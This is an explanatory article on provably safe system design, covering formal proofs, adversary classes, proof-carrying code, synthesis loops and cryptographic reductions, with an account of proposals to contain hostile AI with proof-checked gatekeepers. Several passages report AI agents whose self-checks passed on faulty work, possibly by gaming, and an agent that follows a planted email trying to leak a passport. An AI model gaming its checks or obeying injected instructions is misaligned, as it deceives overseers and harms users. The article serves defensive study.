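# Provably safe system design: proving that no attack can succeed

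## What a proof of security says, and the proposal to build on it

Provably safe system design means building a computer system together with a mathematical proof that attackers of a specified kind cannot make it violate a specified safety property. A program checks each step of the proof, so others do not need to trust the designer's reasoning. This practice is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes programs and machines in logic and reasons about those descriptions. Researchers have recommended it for security since the 1970s, and teams have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, mostly where a failure would be serious enough to justify the work.

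AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers, which makes unproved software riskier to depend on. They are also getting better at writing proofs, which weakens the main reason for not having them. Building a proved system involves a design search, in which the builder looks for a system that is both useful and safe. The builder must also account for the attack search, in which an adversary looks for a way to defeat that system. A proof shows in advance that the attack search will fail, but only for the stated kind of attacker and only within a mathematical description of the system. Most of the disagreement about the method concerns those two limits.

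### From testing to proof

Suppose a login page locks the account after three wrong passwords in a row. A tester would enter one wrong password, then two, then three, and confirm that the page now rejects even the right one. This test is useful, but it covers very few of the possible inputs. Eight-character passwords made of letters and digits allow about 218 trillion guesses at each attempt, and an attacker can mix right and wrong guesses in any order while the account stays open. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing security software in a language designed for proof, draws the same contrast between its own checks. Comparing the output byte for byte with published test vectors checks only the inputs they contain, while a proof that the code meets its specification holds for all inputs.

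A proof can do this because it reasons about the program's rules instead of running the program. Both the rules and the goal therefore have to be exact. The goal is written as a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must never do. "Locks after three wrong attempts" is too loose because it leaves open whether a correct password resets the count. A usable version would be "Between one successful login and the next, the program compares at most three wrong guesses with the stored password."

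The proof also needs a system model, a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. For the login, the model can consist of a counter, which starts at zero, a lock, which starts off, and three rules:

- If the lock is on, reject the attempt and change nothing.
- If the lock is off and the guess is right, open a session and set the counter to zero.
- If the lock is off and the guess is wrong, add one to the counter, and turn the lock on if the counter has reached three.

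A natural property to prove is that the counter never exceeds three. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. "The counter is at most three" is not an invariant in this sense, because not every step preserves it. If the counter is at three and the lock is off, one more wrong guess takes it to four. The real program never reaches three with the lock off, but the statement alone does not rule that out.

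A stronger statement repairs it: the counter is at most three, *and* whenever it equals three the lock is on. This holds at the start. If the lock is on, an attempt changes nothing. If the lock is off, the counter is at most two, so a right guess returns it to zero and a wrong guess raises it to at most three. If it reaches three, the same rule turns the lock on. These cases cover every possible sequence of guesses. Proofs about real systems have far more state and far more rules, but many of them have this shape, and much of the skill is in finding a statement strong enough to stay true after every step.

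### Who the attacker is

The login argument assumed that the attacker guesses through the login page, one guess at a time, and learns only whether each guess succeeded. These assumptions define the proof's adversary class, the set of attackers it covers. The designer sets this class by stating what the attackers can see, do and compute. The general claim of a security proof is that the property holds in the model for every attacker in the class, whatever the attacker does.

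Chong, Guttman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* that formal methods matter for security because a proof can establish that every strategy of a given kind will fail. This includes attacks of that kind that nobody has invented yet, which patching known holes can't rule out. They also acknowledge that formal methods always work on models and can exclude only the gaps that those models can express.

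Suppose we widen the class so that the attacker can send many requests at once. If a thousand guesses arrive together, and the server reads the counter for all of them before it writes any result, the program compares all thousand with the password. The theorem about the three rules is still true, but it is useless here because its model assumes that attempts happen one after another. The designer has to add overlapping requests to the model, and will then find a counterexample, a specific attack that breaks the property. The fix is to make reading and updating the counter a single indivisible operation, and then to prove the property for the new design.

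Other attackers break other assumptions. An attacker who can cut the power may reset the counter to zero if the program keeps it only in working memory. An attacker with an accurate clock may work out how many leading characters were correct from how long each rejection takes, if the comparison stops at the first mismatch. Security engineers call this a side channel, a leak through timing, power use or shared hardware that isn't part of the program's logic.

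Some problems come from the specification rather than the class. An attacker can make two wrong guesses, wait for the owner to log in and reset the counter, then make two more, and repeat this for years. This satisfies the specification above, though it surely isn't what the owner wanted. The specification also allows a malicious stranger to lock the owner out with three deliberate errors.

A theorem that covers a wider class of attackers is more valuable but harder to prove. Sometimes widening the class makes the theorem false, and the design has to change. Almost any system can be proved secure against a narrow enough class, so "proved secure" means little until one knows which attackers the proof leaves out.

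### Why checking is cheap

A formal proof spells out every logical step, so that each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. People write such proofs in programs called proof assistants. The best known are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Each one contains a small proof checker, usually called the kernel, which accepts or rejects the finished proof.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a proof takes a hundred steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, a blind search faces 10<sup>100</sup> candidates, while checking the finished proof takes a hundred comparisons. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and notes that a checker for the proof language Metamath takes 350 lines of Python.

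The finder of a proof need not be honest or even competent, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof whatever its source. But people must still trust what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to show that the real system is secure. That includes the specification, the system model, the assumptions about the attacker, the proof checker, and every unverified part of the system. For the login, the unverified parts might include the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the database that stores the counter. Chong and colleagues observe that engineers build systems in layers, assuming at each layer that the one below works as expected, and that failures frequently come from a mismatch between neighbouring layers.

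The checker itself is less of a worry than most of that list, but it can still have flaws. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that the public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports labelled "false". These concern ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The essay also warns that Lean's features for extending its own notation and proof commands could let a dishonest author disguise what a file proves. Its authors still work on the method and want hardened proof cores as part of it. Flaws of this kind sit in a small, fixed body of code that many people can inspect, which is better than having to inspect every proof.

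The specification is harder to delegate. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI systems, argues that formalisation reduces the human job to checking that the formal statement is the theorem people meant. This is much less work than reading the proof, but no proof checker can do it, because a checker has no access to what they meant.

### Accepting code from a stranger

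Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one to build a working mechanism, which they called proof-carrying code. An operating-system kernel can run faster if it lets applications install small pieces of machine code inside it, but a stray memory access in that code could corrupt the whole system. The existing defences were to interpret the code, which was slow, to insert safety checks throughout it, or to require a restrictive programming language. Necula and Lee instead asked the author of the code to send a proof that it was safe.

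The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. Its core is an idealised processor that gets stuck whenever a program attempts a forbidden memory access, so a program is safe if it never gets stuck. The policy also includes the logical rules a proof may use and a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code. The code's author then runs a standard procedure that works backwards through the instructions, collecting the condition under which each memory access is allowed. The result is one logical statement, the safety predicate. The author proves it and ships the proof with the code.

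When the code arrives, the kernel recomputes the predicate from the machine code it received, rather than trusting the version from the code's author, and checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly that predicate. If it does, the code runs at full speed with no further safety checks.

In one example, each entry in a table holds a tag and a data word, and user code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program adds one to the data word when the tag allows it. Its safety predicate reduces to the claim that, given the precondition, both words are readable, and the data word is writable if the tag is not zero. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

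Recomputing the predicate also protects against tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, its predicate will very likely change, and the old proof will no longer match it. If someone alters both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the new code also obeys the policy. The kernel can therefore accept code without a signature, whoever wrote it.

Their main experiment used four packet filters, small routines that decide which network messages an application wants to receive, each between 8 and 47 instructions long. Their theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", found a proof in about 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C, validated each proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, so even for programs this small, finding a proof took thousands of times longer than checking it. The filters ran about ten times as fast as the interpreted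 filters then in standard use. This speedup made up for the time spent on the one-time check after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the busy network they measured.

The filters were easy to verify because they had no loops, and a loop needs an invariant, which somebody has to supply. Necula and Lee named automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. The following year, Necula wrote in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver still had to trust the implementation of a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy. The policy is the larger burden. The idealised processor deliberately leaves out the pipeline, caches, timing and interrupts because they don't affect which memory a program touches, so a program that leaked a secret through its timing would pass the check.

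The untrusted supplier of code is now often an AI system, and there is direct evidence for treating AI systems as untrusted. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote verified programs that check the answers of automated reasoning tools. The paper reports several faults, and in every case the agent's own checks had passed. For example, one set of parser tests passed but failed to detect three deliberately broken versions of the parser. The data could not separate honest error from gaming, but the difference hardly matters for deciding whether to trust the agents. By the end, the trusted base no longer included the agents' code, tests or reports. It still included the proof kernels, the compilers, the front end of one verification tool, a few parsers, the specifications and the tools that guard the specifications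 against alteration.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research propose extending this arrangement from packet filters to every machine that a hostile AI system might use to cause a catastrophe. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people in every area, and they assume that some of it will be malicious or will serve malicious people.

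The plan begins with AI systems discovering algorithms and knowledge, which machine learning already does better than people in many fields. AI systems then re-express what they have learned as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. Humans write the specifications with AI assistance. Under the plan, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." The last step is a global industry standard for processors and operating systems that run only programs with a valid proof of compliance, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. An operating system could store the results of its checks so that it checks each program only once.

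Most of the final programs would not be neural networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this is controversial. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. Instead, a model would write conventional code directly, or a second AI system would study the trained network and extract its algorithm. Tegmark has described a small demonstration of extraction. His group trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated procedure turned what it had learned into Python code. A proof in the verification language Dafny then established that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Tegmark called this a toy example, and addition is much simpler than what a language model does.

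For physical equipment, the paper introduces "provable contracts", rules that secure hardware checks before a device acts. In its example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it by drone. Under the proposal, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof of safety, the data-centre chips would not run uncertified software, the DNA synthesiser would not start, and the drones would stay on the ground. The attack would have to get past all of these checks. The proposed work would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. The chips could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep operating, so that a regulator could stop an AI system by withholding the tokens.

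The plan depends on AI removing the obstacle that Necula and Lee ran into, the labour of finding proofs. This was a forecast in 2023, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that fully automatic code verification did not yet exist. They were optimistic partly because proofs can be broken into pieces. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, a blind search for a proof of 40 symbols covers about a trillion candidates, while two separate searches for halves of 20 symbols cover about two million in total. Splitting the proof helps only when somebody can guess a useful halfway point, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at this.

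They prefer proof to every other safeguard because its strength does not depend on how clever the opponent is. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what physical law forbids. By contrast, a sufficiently capable AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a weapon. Evaluations can reveal that a model has a problem but cannot establish that it has none. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer may still leave prompts that trigger it.

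They add an argument from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a system with no proof of safety must have some way of failing, which a strong enough adversary may well find. This argument is about which proofs exist, so it is more limited than it may seem. A system for which nobody has found a proof may still be safe, and the shortest proof of its safety might be far too long for anyone to find or write down.

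The central claim about falsehoods is correct, but it is narrower than the conclusion that Tegmark and Omohundro draw from it. An attacker could get past the login page by sending a thousand requests at once, if the model left that out, without having to prove that four is at most three. The appeal to physics has the same limit. No adversary can break a physical law, but this makes a device safe only if its designers correctly described its physical behaviour down to whatever level the adversary can reach. The software part of the proposal had a working precursor from 1996, while the hardware part was a research agenda. The paper's open problems include a usable formalism for proving things about hardware, formal models of tamper detection, and trustworthy sensors. Whether anyone can supply these for real machines, let alone for biology, is in dispute.

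### Protecting infrastructure, or proving that an AI behaves

People use "provably safe AI" for two different aims, and the 2023 paper includes both. It proposes DNA synthesisers and computer chips that no AI system can subvert. It also discusses proof-carrying AGI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

When the aim is to protect infrastructure, the theorem is about the synthesiser, the chip or the login page. The AI system appears in the theorem only as a member of the adversary class, so nobody needs to understand it. The login proof holds whether a person or a superintelligence is guessing, because its only assumption about the guesser is how guesses arrive. The designers also choose which system to prove secure, and can keep simplifying it until a proof is feasible. But the proof doesn't make the AI system behave any better. An AI system that can't get past the login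 page can still phone the owner and persuade them to reveal the password.

Proving that an AI system itself behaves safely is much harder. The system is usually a trained network that nobody designed line by line, and the specification has to define words like "lie" and "harm" in exact mathematical terms.

Omohundro has since clarified that he focuses on infrastructure. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals to an adversary's sensors, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. Each would be designed so that adversaries in a specified class provably cannot violate specified criteria, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. He doubts that bounding the behaviour of large neural networks will be fruitful. He would leave a network's computation unrestricted but, before it could act in a dangerous setting,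 require it to supply a program or plan with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, which a simple gatekeeper would check. For DNA synthesis, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else, so it would not need to work out which sequences are harmful.

The two aims are easiest to confuse in the case of the gatekeeper, because it restrains what an AI system does without establishing anything about the system. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) have built a detailed version for AI agents that make purchases and bookings. A family and a travel agency might agree that the agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the passport only to the consulate. Each action the agent requests must carry a proof, written in Lean, that these terms will hold throughout.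 A program called the Airlock itself determines what must be proved, checks the proof, and only then performs the action.

In their example, the agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no qualifying rating, and the request fails because the statement the agent would have to prove is false. Later the agent follows instructions in a planted email and tries to send the passport to a stranger, and that request fails in the same way. The Airlock blocks both requests without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related scheme, in which the agent attaches a short cryptographic certificate that its action satisfies an agreed rule. The receiver can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

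Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold for every agent, including malicious ones. Instead of the agents, the parties must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. If the booking tool can charge a fee that its description omits, the family may pay more than 2,000 euros even if every proof is valid.

A gatekeeper also controls only what passes through it, so no proof checker would constrain an AI system running on its own hidden machines. Omohundro grants that this could be a huge problem. He hopes that all AI systems will eventually operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger in the years before it exists.

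## The two searches in theory

One sentence of logic contains both the design search and the attack search:

*There is a design d such that, for every attack a, Safe(d, a).*

Logicians write it as ∃*d* ∀*a* Safe(*d*, *a*). Here *d* ranges over the systems the builder is willing to consider, and *a* over everything the adversary class allows. Safe(*d*, *a*) means that, in the system model, design *d* meets its specification when the attacker does *a*. For the login page, a single *a* can be a whole strategy that picks each guess based on earlier rejections.

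The order of the phrases "there is a design" and "for every attack" matters. If "there is a design" comes first, the builder must commit to one design, which the attacker may study before choosing an attack. If "for every attack" comes first, the claim is much weaker and describes ordinary patching, in which somebody finds a hole and the vendor ships a version without it.

Some designs satisfy the sentence but are useless, such as a login page that rejects everybody or a computer that nobody switches on. The builder therefore also requires Useful(*d*). This condition is often a for-every statement too, about legitimate users instead of attackers, so adding it usually leaves the logical form unchanged.

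The two conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose the login page must allow at most three wrong guesses between successful logins, and must also admit the owner whenever the owner types the right password. After three wrong guesses, the page must still check the next guess, because it may come from the owner. If that guess is wrong, the page has allowed a fourth wrong guess and broken its limit. No design can satisfy both conditions, and it is better to learn this before building anything.

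### How hard each search is

An attacker who faces a finished design *d* has one search to do, for an attack *a* that makes Safe(*d*, *a*) false. If *m* bits describe an attack and a quick calculation shows whether it works, the attacker's problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. Trying every attack takes up to 2<sup>*m*</sup> checks, and no known method is fast in every case.

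The builder has to find a design for which the attacker's search has no solution. If *k* bits describe a design and *m* bits describe an attack, brute force may have to check 2<sup>*k*+*m*</sup> pairs of designs and attacks. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) studied a problem of this form for programs with bounded inputs and a bounded number of steps, and noted that it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate, and a complete problem is as hard as any other at its level. Most theorists expect the second level to be strictly harder than NP, but nobody has proved it.

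The attacker has the easier problem, but a method that always solved it quickly would help the builder just as much. The builder could use it to test any candidate design. The search for a safe design would then become an ordinary NP problem, which the same method would also solve.

Many systems run indefinitely and must respond to inputs as they arrive. Builders often specify them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A typical requirement is that every request is eventually granted. Reactive synthesis produces such a system automatically from its specification. It resembles a game in which the environment moves, the system answers, and the system must satisfy the specification whatever the environment does.

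Some specifications are consistent but impossible to meet. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) gives an example in which the system's output now has to match an input that arrives later, so the system would have to know the future. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton that can guess, and the other from removing the guesses. The function 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> is about 4.3 billion when *n* is 5 and has 309 digits when *n* is 10.

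No algorithm can verify every program when programs have unlimited memory, as an argument Alan Turing made in 1936 shows. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* derives a version closer to security. No program can always determine whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given target state from a given set of starting states. This is the verification problem if the target is an unsafe state and the starting states include everything the attacker might send.

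| Task | Logical form | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a fixed finite design | there is an *a* | NP-complete |
| Verify a fixed finite design | for every *a* | coNP-complete (the mirror image of NP) |
| Find a safe finite design | there is a *d*, for every *a* | complete for the second level |
| Build a reactive system from an LTL formula | a game of unlimited length | doubly exponential |
| Verify an arbitrary program | for every *a* | undecidable (no algorithm exists) |

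### Trading "for every attack" for a proof

Requiring a proof turns the two searches into one. The builder looks for a design *d* together with a proof *p* that *d* is safe, and a proof checker quickly tests *p*. If the proof is reasonably short, this moves the problem from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy down to NP. The builder doesn't have to search through the attacks separately, because a sound checker accepts *p* only if every attack in the model fails.

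The builder gives up every safe design that has no usable proof. For finite systems a proof always exists, because it can list every attack and show that each one fails, but for a design with a 256-bit input that list would have about 10<sup>77</sup> cases. Often there is a much shorter argument, but most complexity theorists believe that, whatever proof system the builder picks, some safe finite designs have no short proof in it. Nobody has proved this in general, but Armin Haken proved it in 1985 for resolution, a simple kind of reasoning that many automatic solvers rely on. His example was that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. A person can see this at once, but resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove it, so the length of a proof depends heavily on the logic the builder uses.

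For unrestricted programs, every sound proof system leaves some safe programs without a proof. This follows from Turing's result. Two searches can run side by side on a program, one for attacks and the other for proofs of safety. If an attack exists, the first search eventually finds it. If every safe program had a proof, the second search would eventually find one whenever no attack exists. Together the searches would then decide, for every program, whether it is safe, which no algorithm can do.

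The builder can often do without designs that can't be proved safe, because one good design is enough. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend producing the code and the proof together. They observe that good programmers already have an argument in mind for why their code is correct. A builder who works this way starts from an argument and writes code to fit it, so they are unlikely to end up with a design that can't be proved safe.

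### The halting-problem objection

Critics often cite Turing's result, or a generalisation of it called Rice's theorem, against the idea of provably safe systems. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. *Design, Implement and Verify* sets out the argument as it applies to AI. "Friendly" is a yes-or-no property of a program, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide which AI systems have it.

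Omohundro, who had described the limits that Gödel and Turing found in his *logic for safety* (2015), replies that nobody needs to verify general software, because builders can choose designs they are able to verify. *Design, Implement and Verify* gives the same answer and adds that the objection would otherwise rule out writing any useful software. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes the point with a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what that program will do, which is consistent with Rice's theorem because the theorem is about a single procedure that has to work for every program.

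This reply answers the objection as critics usually state it, but it limits what the builder can make. One way to keep programs verifiable is to restrict the language they are written in. Solar-Lezama and colleagues designed a language that allows only finite programs, such as one that multiplies matrices of known size, and excludes those that search trees of arbitrary size. A computer can in principle answer every question about a program in this language, but a builder whose product needs unbounded search has to use something else. No theorem establishes how many useful systems can be built under restrictions like these.

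The reply also depends on the builder choosing the program, which isn't possible when an operating system runs other people's code. Proof-carrying code addresses this by having the kernel reject any program that arrives without a valid proof, including some that are safe.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives a newer impossibility result. It calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The paper proves that no system can be all three under these definitions, for tasks including program verification. An argument in the same style changes Turing's program D so that it asks an AI system whether D halts, does the opposite of any answer, and loops forever if it gets none. A safe system cannot answer, because either answer would be false, so D loops. A person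 who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and conclude that D runs forever, but the system can never give that answer.

The result means that no automated verifier, however capable, can settle every program that people can. This probably matters little for engineering. D is hard for the verifier only because somebody designed it around that verifier, and someone building a secure file server has no reason to write such a program.

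### Letting attacks guide the design

Even a verifiable design has to come from somewhere, and trying all of them is hopeless for anything large. Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced a method now known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which uses the attack search to steer the design search. It repeats three steps:

1. Propose a design that withstands every attack collected so far. If there is none, stop, because the problem has no solution.
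2. Search for an attack on the proposed design.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the collection and return to step 1. If a proof shows that there is none, stop and keep the design.

Suppose a program copies each incoming message, together with a 2-byte header, into a 10-byte buffer. If the message is too long, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Many real attacks begin this way. The attacker chooses the message length *n*, from 0 to 255 bytes. The builder chooses a limit *c*, from 0 to 15, and the program accepts a message if *n* ≤ *c*. A pair (*n*, *c*) is unsafe if the program accepts a message that doesn't fit, which happens when *n* ≤ *c* and *n* + 2 > 10. The builder wants the largest safe limit, to keep the program as useful as possible.

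Brute force checks 16 limits against 256 lengths, or 4,096 pairs. The loop instead starts with the largest limit, *c* = 15, and looks for an attack. Suppose it finds *n* = 9, which needs 11 bytes. That message overflows the buffer under every limit that accepts it, so it rules out all seven limits from 9 to 15. The loop's second proposal is the largest remaining limit, *c* = 8, and the search ends there with a proof of safety: if *n* ≤ 8, then *n* + 2 ≤ 10.

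The attack search might instead have returned *n* = 15, which defeats only *c* = 15, then *n* = 14 against *c* = 14, and so on down to *n* = 9. The loop would have reached the same answer, but it would have needed seven counterexamples instead of one.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) analyzes how much the choice of counterexample matters in general. If there are finitely many candidate designs, the loop always ends, but it needs at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out any one candidate. For message limits this number is two, the longest message to accept and the shortest to refuse. In the buffer example, *n* = 9 was the shortest to refuse, and trying the largest limit first made the other example unnecessary.

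If there are infinitely many candidates, the loop may run forever. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) reports that, counterintuitively to its authors, an attack search that always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't let the loop solve any problem it couldn't solve with arbitrary counterexamples. However, Jha and Seshia prove that a loop with unlimited memory solves strictly fewer problems if it sees only counterexamples smaller than the correct runs it has already seen. They compare this restriction to the industrial habit of simulating a system only for about as long as its known good runs last.

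In the programming language of Solar-Lezama and colleagues, a programmer writes a sketch, which is a partial program with holes in it, and a slow but clear program that serves as the specification. The synthesiser must fill the holes so that the two programs agree on every input. One solver proposes values for the holes, and another looks for a counterexample, an input on which the programs disagree. The original experiments showed that a few counterexamples can be enough to find the right values.

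Their largest test was one round of the AES cipher, in which the synthesiser had to fill in 32,768 bits of lookup tables. The 128-bit message block alone allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> inputs, yet the loop finished after 655 iterations, in a little over an hour. The finished cipher ran less than 10 percent slower than a hand-optimised version from the OpenSSL library. Across their benchmarks, the number of counterexamples grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits in the design and didn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

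The buffer's proof has a gap, however. A programmer might write the check as *n* + 2 ≤ 10, which is equivalent to *n* ≤ 8 for whole numbers. But if the processor does the addition in 8 bits, the result can only be 0 to 255, and larger sums start again from 0. The sum is then 0 for *n* = 254 and 1 for *n* = 255. Both pass the check, so the program copies a message of 254 or 255 bytes, plus its header, into a 10-byte buffer.

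The one-line proof is still valid for whole numbers, but the processor uses fixed-width arithmetic, which can wrap. An attack search over a model with 8-bit addition would have found *n* = 254 immediately. Comparing *n* with 8 directly fixes the problem because there is no addition to wrap. Solar-Lezama and colleagues avoid this mistake by translating both programs into formulas over individual bits, which reproduce the language's fixed-width arithmetic exactly.

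### Attackers with limited computing power

For a cipher, the claim that no attack can succeed is false, because an attacker could guess the key by luck, and one with unlimited time could try every key. Cryptographers therefore prove the weaker claim that an attacker who uses at most a stated amount of computation has a negligible chance of success, meaning one too small to matter.

No one knows how to prove even this outright. For ciphers with keys much shorter than the messages, a proof would also show that P differs from NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers instead use a reduction, which proves security on the assumption that some well-studied problem is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number.

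The proof assumes that some attacker A breaks the scheme, then describes an algorithm B that uses A to solve the hard problem. B hides an instance of the problem in the public key it gives to A, and answers A's queries as the real system would. When A succeeds, B turns A's output into the solution. If nobody can solve the hard problem in reasonable time, no such A exists. B doesn't depend on how A works, so the argument covers every attacker within the computing limit. Chong and colleagues count modern cryptography as a formal method in the broad sense, and name EasyCrypt and CryptoVerif among the tools that support such reasoning.

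Suppose the attacker A may make 2<sup>60</sup> queries, and B has to guess in advance which one will matter. B succeeds only once for every 2<sup>60</sup> times that A does. If the best method for the hard problem takes 2<sup>128</sup> operations, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes about 2<sup>68</sup> operations, which a rich attacker can manage. A reduction is called loose if it loses this much security and tight if it loses little.

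In a series of papers that began with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004, one of Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes's main complaints was that designers cite a loose proof and then choose key sizes as if it were tight. At those sizes the theorem is true but may guarantee almost nothing. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, rejected their critique in a 2006 essay. Defenders of reductions usually answer that an attack in the gap between the proven and assumed security would have to exploit the looseness, and that practical schemes have rarely failed in this way. A designer who wants the full guarantee can also use longer keys. For elliptic-curve schemes, making up a loss of 2<sup>60</sup> means going from a 256-bit curve to one of about 376 bits, which is slower.

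Both sides are partly right, because they are defending different uses of the proof. Even a loose reduction is a good reason to think that the scheme has no basic structural flaw, but it gives little reason to trust a particular key length.

In *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015) tried to apply this style of argument to ordinary software, which they assume will always contain security holes. One defence they analyse scrambles a program's instructions with a secret random key and unscrambles each one just before it runs. If an attacker injects code without knowing the key, unscrambling turns it into gibberish. They aim to show that the attack's probability of success is at most a constant times the probability of guessing the key.

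For 32-bit ARM processors, they calculate that an injected instruction has at most a 1 in 2<sup>25</sup> chance of being valid, because there are fewer than 2<sup>7</sup> instructions and 2<sup>32</sup> possible words. This bound is wrong because it counts kinds of instruction and leaves out their operands. A single addition instruction has thousands of versions that use different registers, so a random word is much more likely to be valid than they calculate. The defence may still work, since an attacker needs particular instructions and not just valid ones.

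Ganesh and colleagues also concede that, unlike cryptographers, they cannot cover every attacker with limited computing power. They have to name the attack technique, because new techniques keep breaking the assumptions behind the defences. For example, an attacker can chain together pieces of code already in the program instead of injecting new code.

### When an attack search finds nothing

Some attack searches are exhaustive. If a solver covers all 256 message lengths and finds no overflow, it proves the design safe in that model. Most are not exhaustive, and Jha and Seshia distinguish the two kinds in their theory. One kind of checker accepts a design only if the design is correct. The other reports only that it found no counterexample, so a synthesis loop that relies on it may stop at a broken design.

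Random testing is the most familiar search of the second kind. The faulty check in the buffer example goes wrong for 2 of the 256 lengths, so 100 random tests miss the fault about 46 percent of the time. With 32-bit lengths, only 2 of the 4.3 billion values are bad, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss both. A long run of passed tests shows that failures are rare among inputs like those tested. This is useful when the inputs come from ordinary users, but an attacker who has read the code will send one of the two bad lengths.

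If a skilled team would probably have found a hole had there been one, its failure to find any is some evidence that the system is sound. Tegmark and Omohundro's statement that "absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence" is therefore too strong if taken literally. How much evidence the failed search provides depends on how good the searchers were compared with later attackers, which nobody can measure in advance. A proof doesn't depend on that comparison, as long as the attackers stay within its adversary class.

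These differences matter more when a program does the designing. An automated search needs a score for each candidate, and the search may exploit whatever the score overlooks. If the score is the number of tests passed, the search can produce designs that pass the tests and fail elsewhere. If candidates must come with a valid proof, the search can generate them by any method, however unreliable. For example, CryptOpt, a tool for speeding up cryptographic code, makes random changes to a program in assembly language and keeps the fastest version. A separate checker, itself proved correct, then confirms that this version computes the same function as the original.

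A proof checker alone is a poor guide for the search, because it can only accept or reject a candidate, and it rejects almost all the early ones. Counterexamples help because each one rules out a whole group of designs. Giving partial credit for the share of a proof that is complete can mislead the search, since a design with 99 percent of its proof finished may still be highly vulnerable to attack.

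A search that uses proof as its score can also find designs that pass only because of a gap in the model. If it rewards short code and accepts proofs that treat machine integers as unbounded whole numbers, it will not favor a correct buffer check over one that fails when an integer wraps around. The builder has to put everything that matters, including usefulness, into the specification and the model, because the search can give up anything left out to improve the score.

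### Worst cases and ordinary systems

The results in the table describe the hardest problems of each size, which builders can often avoid. According to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), the doubly exponential result for LTL did little to encourage further work on synthesis tools. Researchers later found restricted forms of the logic that need much less computation and are still useful, and applied them to hardware protocols and to controllers for physical machines.

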